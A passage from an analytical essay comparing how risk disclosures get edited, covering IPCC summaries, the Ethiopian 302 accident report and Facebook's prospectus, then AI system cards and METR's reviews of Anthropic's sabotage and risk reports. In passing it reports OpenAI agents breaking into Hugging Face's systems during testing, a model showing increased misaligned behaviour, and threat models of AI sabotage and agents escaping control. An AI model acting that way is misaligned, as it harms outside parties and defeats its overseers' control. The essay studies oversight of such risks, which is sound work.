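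The rule that protects the chapters worked better. RealClimate (2014), a blog by climate scientists, reported that the income figures were still in the Technical Summary. One showed that emissions had risen over ten years in upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, but stagnated in high-income countries. That July, the political scientist David Victor and colleagues used this material in the journal *Science* to argue that future climate agreements needed the emerging economies. According to Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, three other contributors to the volume defended government approval in the same issue, arguing that it is "precisely what makes the IPCC distinct" from other technical reports. A government that has approved a sentence will find it harder to dispute later, and this is the main thing the IPCC gets in exchange for the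 deletions.

Outsiders can also see much of the editing. The Bulletin names the countries that speak in the full session, but usually not those that speak in contact groups, where Stavins saw most of the pressure. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* used the Bulletin's account to argue that large emitters and fossil fuel producers had weakened another summary, which governments approved in 2023. Journalists could not have written such an article about the Vioxx label until Merck's files became public.

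### Air accident reports

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for accident investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative. Their interests often conflict, because one may be defending an airline and another a manufacturer.

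The lead investigator must send these countries a draft of the final report. Under the rules that applied until recently, they had 60 days to comment. The investigator had to change the report if they accepted a comment and, if they rejected it, append it at the country's request. ICAO guidance limits appended comments to specific technical points on which the two sides could not agree. The current edition of Annex 13, from July 2024, allows 30 days for comments, or up to 60 on request, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation.

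This procedure does not require agreement, so no country has a veto. The investigator keeps control of the conclusions, and readers who doubt them can find the objections in the same document.

The crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was an unusually hard test of the procedure for handling edits to air accident reports. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed on 10 March 2019, minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor on the nose had sent false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. These readings triggered MCAS, automatic software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS had also contributed to the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX less than five months earlier. Ethiopia led the investigation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, represented the country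 that had designed and built the aircraft.

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash. They linked to an outdated version of the NTSB's comments instead of appending the latest one. The NTSB published its comments itself on 27 December. It also said that the final report differed significantly from the last draft it had seen, and it published more comments, on the final version, on 24 January 2023.

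| Question | Ethiopia's final report | NTSB's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the sensor fail? | Probably an unexplained electrical fault | A foreign object, most likely a bird, broke off its vane |
| Could the pilots have recovered? | The software's activation was "unrecoverable" | Yes, if they had followed the existing procedures |
| Did airlines have information about MCAS? | Documentation for crews was lacking | Boeing had sent it to all operators four months before the crash |

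The two investigators agreed on the main point, that MCAS's nose-down commands were a cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* (2023) quotes Ethiopia's statement of probable cause, which lists those commands and the faulty sensor data behind them. The investigators disagreed over what else to include.

Both countries had an interest in who was held responsible. Ethiopia's government owned the airline, and the NTSB's objections shifted some responsibility from an American manufacturer to the airline's pilots and their training. But the NTSB had physical evidence for the bird strike, and said it had given this to the Ethiopian investigators, who left it out of the report. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, an aviation writer's comparison of the versions, says the NTSB's conclusion drew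 on tests by Collins Aerospace.

France's accident investigator, the BEA, made a similar complaint. According to Fear of Landing, the BEA said Ethiopia had removed exchanges between the pilots and had replaced the comments the BEA wanted appended with a link to a document that did not contain them. France had no obvious reason to favour Boeing, whose main rival, Airbus, is based in Toulouse. The BEA's complaint therefore supports the NTSB's complaint about procedure, though not necessarily its view of what caused the sensor to fail.

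By the test used for the other cases, the Ethiopian report did not weaken the warning about MCAS, the gravest danger and the centre of its findings, but it did weaken the warning about other hazards. An airline that read only the report would learn less than the evidence supported about how a bird strike can disable a sensor and how much depends on training pilots for the resulting fault. Ethiopia may have thought that dwelling on the pilots would distract from a design that had already killed people in Indonesia. That would be a reason to put the NTSB's comments in an appendix, which would have left Ethiopia's findings unchanged.

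The procedure failed because no international body can order a country to append comments to its report, whereas the FDA has been able to order drug label changes since 2007. The comments are public only because the NTSB had the staff and standing to publish them itself. A smaller country's objections might have attracted little notice. Readers who download the Ethiopian report still have to know the comments exist and look for them elsewhere. Consultation also covers only the draft, so an investigator can later make changes that nobody else has had a chance to answer.

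A country can also avoid appending anything by not publishing a report. IFALPA's *Publication of Final Reports* (2025) is a joint position on this problem from seven aviation organisations, including airlines, airports, manufacturers and pilots. Annex 13 asks for a final report within 12 months if possible, and for a public statement on each anniversary of the accident until the report appears. According to an ICAO working paper, an amendment adopted in 2019 deals with countries that publish neither. Any country that took part in the investigation can ask the lead investigator for permission to release a statement on the safety issues, and can go ahead if it gets no answer within 30 days. This is a clever rule, because the investigator can no longer block a statement by not replying. But the investigator can still refuse, and a statement on safety issues is much less than a report. In *Silence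 as Risk*, a law firm's article, Stovold, Wilson and Bond (2026) argue that an unpublished report may itself be a safety failure.

### Share prospectuses

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. Its main part, the prospectus, includes a list of risk factors. The risks are financial, but the editing problem is familiar because the company writes the text, wants people to buy, and knows more than they do.

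Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of shares sue for damages if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company itself has almost no defence except that the buyer already knew the truth or that something else caused the loss.

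Few other disclosure rules go as far as section 11. In April 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, which applies to companies' ordinary statements, does not cover pure omissions. It does cover half-truths, which are statements made misleading by what the company left out. The Court contrasted this with section 11, under which Congress also allowed lawsuits over the silence itself.

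The SEC's staff review the draft but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. They send a comment letter listing passages they consider unclear, incomplete or unsupported, and the company replies in writing and files an amended draft, sometimes over several rounds. The staff rarely dictate wording, but the company cannot sell its shares until the SEC declares the registration statement effective, so delay hurts the company. Merck was already selling Vioxx while its label was under dispute, so delay kept the old text in place and cost the company nothing in sales.

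The SEC has published the letters and replies since 2005. It now waits at least 20 business days after a review ends before releasing them. Companies can ask it to keep commercially sensitive parts of their replies confidential.

Facebook's share offering in 2012 shows how such an exchange can strengthen a warning. The company filed its first draft on 1 February. It earned about 85% of its revenue from advertising, and roughly half its users had visited it on a phone during the previous December, but it did not yet show advertisements on phones. In the draft, the company warned that if people moved from computers to phones and it could not find a way to make money there, its results "may be negatively affected".

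In a letter of 28 February, the SEC's staff objected to that phrase. They asked Facebook to assume that the move to phones continued and its attempts to earn money from them failed, and to explain the consequences fully. In its final prospectus, published in May, the company changed the sentence to say that, under the same conditions, its financial performance and ability to increase revenue "would be negatively affected". The new wording leaves doubt only about whether those conditions would occur, and no longer about whether harm would follow if they did. The bold heading above the paragraph still used "may".

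On 9 May Facebook made the draft more concrete by adding that, in the current quarter, daily users were still growing faster than the number of advertisements it delivered, partly because of phone use. A reader who compared the versions could now see that the risk had begun to happen. The stronger warning did not discourage buyers much, as the company raised the expected price range the following week and sold its shares on 17 May at $38 each. By early September the price had fallen below $18.

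Investors sued under section 11, alleging that Facebook had already lowered its internal revenue forecasts because of the shift to phones, and that bank analysts had learned of this by telephone while ordinary buyers had not. They argued that a warning that something may happen is misleading if it has already happened. Facebook answered that it had disclosed the trend and had no duty to publish its forecasts. Judge Robert Sweet let the case go ahead in December 2013, but Facebook settled for $35 million in 2018, before a trial could decide whether the prospectus had been misleading. By then the company earned most of its advertising revenue from phones, but that was not known in May 2012, and courts judge a prospectus by the facts when it took effect.

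The SEC's staff could improve a sentence that looked vague, but they could not ask about forecasts they had not seen. The lawsuit did cover those forecasts, but investors received no money from it until six years later. The public saw the letters in June 2012, about a month after the sale, which was too late to help the first buyers.

Critics of liability for omissions usually object that it produces long lists of generic risks. A company may have to pay for leaving out a risk, but no court will penalise it for adding one too many. Lawyers therefore warn investors that the economy may weaken, key staff may leave and competitors may do better, which are true of almost any company. Specific warnings are more useful, but they can hurt the company by frightening buyers or showing a rival where it is weak. Over-warning of this kind can weaken a disclosure even when nothing is deleted, because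 a serious danger can end up on the twentieth page of a list, where few readers will notice it.

The SEC has accepted much of this criticism. In 1998 it told companies not to list risks that could apply to any company, but the lists kept growing. Under rules it adopted in 2020, a company whose risk section exceeds 15 pages must put a summary of no more than two pages near the front, and generic risks must go at the end under their own heading. This limits how deeply a company can bury a risk, but the company still chooses which risks go into the summary.

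In comment letters, by contrast, SEC staff regularly tell companies to replace a general risk with the particular facts behind it, or to delete reassuring phrases from a warning, such as a reminder of how well the company has managed the problem so far. Some of the most effective edits in the drug and air quality cases added reassurances of this kind. Here the regulator asks the author to remove them, and both the request and the reply become public.

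## Pressures on AI system cards, 2025 to 2026

The evidence of pressure on AI system cards is mostly indirect, because developers write their own cards and outsiders normally see only the finished text. SEC staff, by comparison, comment on a draft prospectus and later publish their letters. Journalists have documented cards that appeared late or contained little, and releases with no card at all. Current and former employees have described a rush to launch. This evidence shows the conditions in which people write the cards, but it includes no draft card and no testimony that anyone softened a particular sentence. Merck's files on Vioxx, by contrast, also showed what the company and the regulator had first proposed.

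### How developers produce a card

Developers have described only in outline how they produce system cards. Their staff test a model before release, sometimes with outside help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, credits CAIS, an AI safety non-profit, with contributing to one evaluation. Employees then write up the results. At OpenAI, David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Developers can also revise a card after publishing it, as Anthropic did two days after it released Fable 5.

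These accounts do not explain who approves the final wording, whether lawyers and communications staff edit the draft, or what happens when the person who ran a test objects to the way the card describes it. FDA rules require the agency to record such disagreements.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has come closest to describing interference with texts about risk. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across most tasks). He also said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what the company considered appropriate to publish. He was talking about research rather than system cards. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

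Whether the staff who write a system card can insist on a sentence also depends on whom they report to. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its newly titled vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. David Graham had made a similar complaint about the position of safety staff at the FDA.

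OpenAI later broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its biology and cybersecurity specialists into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that many security organisations have done the same and considered it an improvement, because it puts analysts next to engineers. But before the change, a named team decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and regulators, reporters and staff could hold that team to its decision.

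### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March and April 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three earlier promises to publish such reports. At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul pledge allowed companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

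On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined the model. The six-page card appeared about two weeks later, three weeks after the release.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's model card "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He pointed out that it lacked results from attempts to get dangerous output from the model, such as instructions for a biological weapon. He thought Google might not have finished testing, or might have decided to withhold results until it released the model to all its users.

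Google answered that the release was a "preview", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). It said it would publish a fuller technical report when the final version became generally available, and it denied breaking any commitment. Google's position is partly reasonable, because a developer may change a preview model before the final release, which would make a detailed report on the early version misleading. But people were already using the preview through two of Google's services, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. These users had no safety information for three weeks. Such a delay counts as weakening if the withheld results would have raised a reader's estimate of the risk, but nobody outside Google knew whether they would have.

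Google's two statements are also hard to reconcile. If it had finished its evaluations before the release, as the spokesperson said, it could have published a summary the same day. A company with time to prepare benchmark comparisons for a launch also has time to write a few pages on safety.

Google also told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this could leave out versions that a company trains further for specialised uses, such as coding or cybersecurity, because these can behave quite differently from the original model.

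### Missing and thin cards elsewhere

Fortune's two articles also cover other releases from the first months of 2025.

| Release | Safety documentation | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | System card, weeks after release | None reported |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six-page model card, three weeks after release | The model was a preview |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Model card of similar length and detail to Google's | None reported |
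| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | Technical safety report | None needed |

OpenAI said it did not publish a report on GPT-4.1 because its reasoning models, such as o3, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. This is a fair argument if the reports on the stronger models describe every danger GPT-4.1 could pose. However, OpenAI had also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its published evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks that fell below the company's threshold for withholding a model. That gave Kahn and Nolan grounds to question the missing report, and they pointed out that without one, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed the threshold.

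A developer can also narrow a card before drafting begins by deciding not to test for a danger. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people into harmful actions or false beliefs, from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it assesses before release. Comparing drafts of later cards would not reveal this change, since there would be no result to delete. OpenAI announced the change, however, and some governance experts praised the company for explaining its process and clarifying its release policy. Others were alarmed, partly because the updated framework also allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

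In each of these cases, Fortune could identify no penalty for the developer beyond bad publicity. The promises were voluntary, but California and the European Union have since turned part of them into law.

### How launch speed affects the evidence

The o3 report came out with the models, but a complete and punctual report can still be based on hurried tests. Shortly before the release, the technology news site Windows Central quoted someone familiar with the testing of o3 who said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and who called the haste "reckless". The site also reported speculation that outside testers would have less than a week. This is one anonymous source, but it raises a problem that editing the card cannot solve. A tester who looks for a dangerous ability for six days and does not find it will truthfully report finding nothing. Readers will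 be more reassured by this than they should be unless the card also says how long the test lasted.

OpenAI's management has agreed that the pace increased. In a memo obtained by Maxwell Zeff of WIRED, Chen announced the reorganisation of the safety teams and wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". He added that this had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever before, and gave this as a reason for bringing safety and research together. Critics also describe shorter cycles, but they and the company's leaders disagree about whether safety staff can still do the work properly.

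There is good evidence that safety concerns sometimes delay or stop a model's release. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of a model because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer doing so for that reason. Around the beginning of October the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Neither decision would make sense if managers simply overrode their testers. But companies stop a model in response to severe findings, and they are more likely to soften the wording of a finding that is uncomfortable but not serious enough to stop the launch.

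### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and led transparency work on the safety team. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He would have been well placed to see whether colleagues routinely toned down OpenAI's safety reports.

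Robinson objected to OpenAI's pace and culture. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought it needed. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was that, during testing, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted AI developers to plan as slowly as nuclear power plants and busy airports do, with several layers of backup. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

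Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces the longest extracts from Robinson's essay. These extracts first appeared in TechCrunch. Robinson does not allege in them, or in the other press accounts, that anyone at OpenAI edited, softened or suppressed a safety report. That is weak evidence that nobody did. He may have had no complaint about the wording, or he may have felt bound by confidentiality. His essay was also about the culture of the whole company.

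Two of his remarks do bear on the reports. He called the industry's existing measures of whether an AI system shares human values "coarse". Developers report those measures in system cards, so a card can state a result accurately and still reassure readers more than the measurement justifies. He also said he had not stayed to fight for change because he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. Authors under that kind of pressure may leave out a doubtful finding without being asked to, because they have no time to investigate it.

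Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also promised better security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour. The shelved Astra launch supports his claim that the company holds models back. He did not address Robinson's description of the staff's workload, though Chen had partly conceded it in the memo.

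Many readers distrusted Robinson's motives. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but wrote that the decision to speak out was "mine alone". 凤凰网 reported that commenters on the technology forum Hacker News suspected marketing for OpenAI's planned share offering, since alarming claims about AI also make it sound powerful. Others wanted departing employees to reveal how much stock they had held and sold. Those figures would be useful but would not settle whether the company was rushing. One defender argued that in the United States only people with money can afford to speak, which doesn't make what they say false.

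The previous day, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the departure of three alignment and safety researchers from OpenAI, which said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets, but argued that OpenAI should explain what kind of information justified so damaging a step. TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Even if the dismissals were fair, they could discourage employees from leaking a draft.

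### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 illustrates a different pressure, fear of what readers will do with a frank disclosure. The company released the model on 9 June 2026, just over a week after filing confidentially for a share offering. It had previously withheld models of this class from the public because they were good at finding software vulnerabilities, and it relied on new safeguards to make a general release acceptable.

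Most of Fable 5's safeguards were visible. If a user asked about certain subjects in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be collecting the model's answers to train a rival, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, replied and the user received a notice. The 319-page system card also described a hidden safeguard. When someone asked for help building advanced language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse. It could do this by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal signals, or applying a small amount of additional training. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay by Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, quotes the passage in full, including Anthropic's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

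The company explained in the same passage that it was worried about speeding up AI development in general, and about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good protection. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. According to Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, the company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

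Within hours, AI researchers and developers were attacking the policy on social media. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported criticism from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety and from its usual opponents. Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who runs the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

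The next day, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other fields. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Anthropic still refused to help with some of this work and told Fortune that it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in chips and software.

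Anthropic said on social media, in an explanation copied by Willison, that a visible safeguard would have taken longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. An invisible safeguard could be narrower and would block fewer innocent requests by mistake, so the company could release the model sooner. Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false alarms while the company refined the system.

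### What happened to the text

On 11 June Anthropic published a revised card with a list of changes, in which it stated that a previous version had described the original safeguard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic updated the description of the safeguard and the passages that referred to it. It removed a footnote about the alignment, or good behaviour, of models running the earlier safeguard as "no longer relevant". It also deleted the word "further" from one sentence, since the safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others.

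This is a rare case where the public can see two versions of a system card and the developer's reasons for the difference. The revision was a correction, because the product had changed and the old description would have been false. The list of changes also records small corrections, such as a mislabelled figure, which makes it more useful than the haphazard version records researchers have found elsewhere in the industry. However, readers of the current card can learn only that an earlier safeguard existed, and must look elsewhere for the wording that caused the dispute.

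### Does a backlash punish candour?

A cautious lawyer at another company could conclude from Fable 5 that disclosing a safeguard is riskier than omitting it. Anthropic volunteered a paragraph about a restriction that affected three requests in ten thousand, then faced two days of hostile coverage and apologized publicly. If it had left the paragraph out, its customers might never have noticed the restriction, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary mistake. On this view, the next developer with an awkward safeguard will describe it vaguely or not at all.

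The same facts support the opposite reading. Critics learned of the policy because Anthropic had described it, and they got it changed within two days. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly, although he thought it had not fully repaired the loss of trust. The critics mostly objected to the hidden restriction itself, and some to finding it deep in a very long document. Nobody in Fortune's account complained that Anthropic had disclosed too much. Earlier in 2026, the company had also drawn a wave of complaints for disclosing too little, after it quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that developers said made it worse.

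The second reading fits the evidence better, but it does not remove the incentive that worries the first group. Disclosure helped users but hurt the company that made it. Developers have good reason to announce a practice they expect to become public anyway, but much less reason if they think it is undetectable. A rare, invisible restriction is among the hardest practices to detect.

Some frank disclosures draw more criticism than others. About a month after Fable 5, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 showed more concerning misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' intentions) than its earlier models. WIRED gave this one sentence in its article on the departure of OpenAI's head of safety systems. One article cannot show how the press as a whole reacted, but a weaker reaction than to Fable 5 is plausible, because Anthropic's paragraph affected AI developers, who are the people most likely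 to read a system card closely and to have an audience when they complain. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face was far more damaging. It informed regulators and reporters, and two months later Robinson used the incident against the company.

Anthropic continued to publish unwelcome information after June. In the card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic cited "our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behave in cybersecurity tests. But this was a statement about risk in general, and Anthropic was not asking customers to accept a worse product.

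A company can also be candid about one subject while disclosing less about another. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, concluded that Anthropic had understated the seriousness of Fable 5's safety regressions, the ways in which it was less safe than its predecessors. The review also found that the company had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, which usually means data containing questions from the tests a model later takes. Contamination can inflate a model's scores. The review found similar limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic still disclosed more than either about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. No newspaper led with the missing details, although they matter more for judging the test results than the paragraph that caused the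 uproar.

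## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewer, 2025 to 2026

In the Fable 5 dispute, the public could see two versions of a disclosure because Anthropic revised a text it had already published. Anthropic redacts its risk reports before publishing them, but since 2025 it has let an outside evaluator read private text and review the argument. Through one such review, the public learned in November 2026 that the private version of a report had described a risk less reassuringly than the published one.

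The evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI models. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. METR therefore does not depend on Anthropic for fees, but it needs the company's permission to study its unpublished records. That gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, much as the academics in the LSE survey had reason to compromise with the departments that hired them.

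METR's reviews draw on confidential material, so Anthropic has also had a say in what they disclose. Disclosures could therefore become weaker at two points, when Anthropic prepares the public version of its own report and when it edits METR's review of that report.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material.

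METR could therefore compare the two drafts and see what Anthropic had withheld from the public, with no need for a lawsuit or a leak. But the unredacted draft contained only what Anthropic had chosen to show an outsider, so METR could not learn from it what Anthropic's staff knew and had left out of both drafts. In the Vioxx case, a reviewer in METR's position would have read Merck's confidential submission to the FDA but not Scolnick's email. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

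### Sabotage and automated research, February to March 2026

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report in February 2026, on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR (2026) received a version with five passages missing from the public text. METR also used its own measurements of the model, including an estimate of how long a software task the model could complete, so its opinion did not depend entirely on what Anthropic had supplied.

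The report changed during METR's review, and METR (2026) assessed both the 11 February version and one it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the later version "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised a further review if the final changes materially affected its opinion. METR published both reviews, each with an appendix explaining how they differed. Outsiders trying to trace edits to the EPA's chemical assessments had no comparable record.

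In its broader Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it completely, and that this acceleration could itself contribute to a catastrophe.

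The miscounted answer made the risk look slightly smaller than the survey did, and a single answer matters more in a small survey. But METR treated it as a flaw in presentation, and nothing suggests that an earlier draft had the right count. The larger problem was that Anthropic's reassurance went beyond its evidence. METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

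As with the sabotage report, METR wrote a second review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR advised readers to use the original review because it judged the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. This was sensible, because if a developer repairs a report after criticism and the critic publishes only a review of the repaired version, the public never learns how weak the first version was.

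### The redaction summary

In the same weeks, METR also worked on a report covering several companies. It assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

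This gave the companies a chance to remove the most worrying evidence, so METR added a short statement near the top of the public text. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Its later reviews include a similar paragraph, which METR calls a redaction summary.

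A reader who sees a blacked-out passage cannot tell whether it hides a server's address or the main reason for concern, and an editor can also shorten a text without leaving a visible gap. A redaction summary addresses this problem because METR has read the missing material and can tell readers whether it would have mattered to them. By contrast, the governments that edited the 2014 climate summary removed the references that pointed to the deleted evidence.

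A clean statement from METR would be worth much less if a company could also edit the summary or stop METR from publishing.

### What Anthropic told the public in August 2026

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. The report included several disclosures that reflected poorly on the company or could invite criticism. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it did not plan to sell. It also admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on a large number of contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

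Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page document, called some of the information alarming and credited the company with revealing things it did not have to disclose. The praise was conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version could not check.

METR later questioned a passage about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In it, Anthropic said its staff now used its models extensively for research and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products. It said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the same claim on the day of publication.

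*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes and summarises the private version, which METR had. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Outsiders have this sentence without the paragraphs around it, so they cannot tell how strongly Anthropic had qualified it elsewhere.

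From figures in the private report, METR also worked out a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. In its view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

A company working at twice its old speed makes a year's progress in six months, and at 1.97 times it needs about three more days. No measurement of research speed is nearly precise enough to tell these apart, so the published phrase set a firm cutoff in the middle of Anthropic's own range of uncertainty.

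### Why the line was at two

The figure mattered because Anthropic had committed to treating a doubling as a warning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI R&D among the changes to that policy since February.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the version that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

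- It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration could plausibly be due to AI doing the research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

This acceleration is worrying because each model may help to build its successor. If it does, the intervals between generations shrink, and people outside the company have less time to examine each model before a stronger one replaces it.

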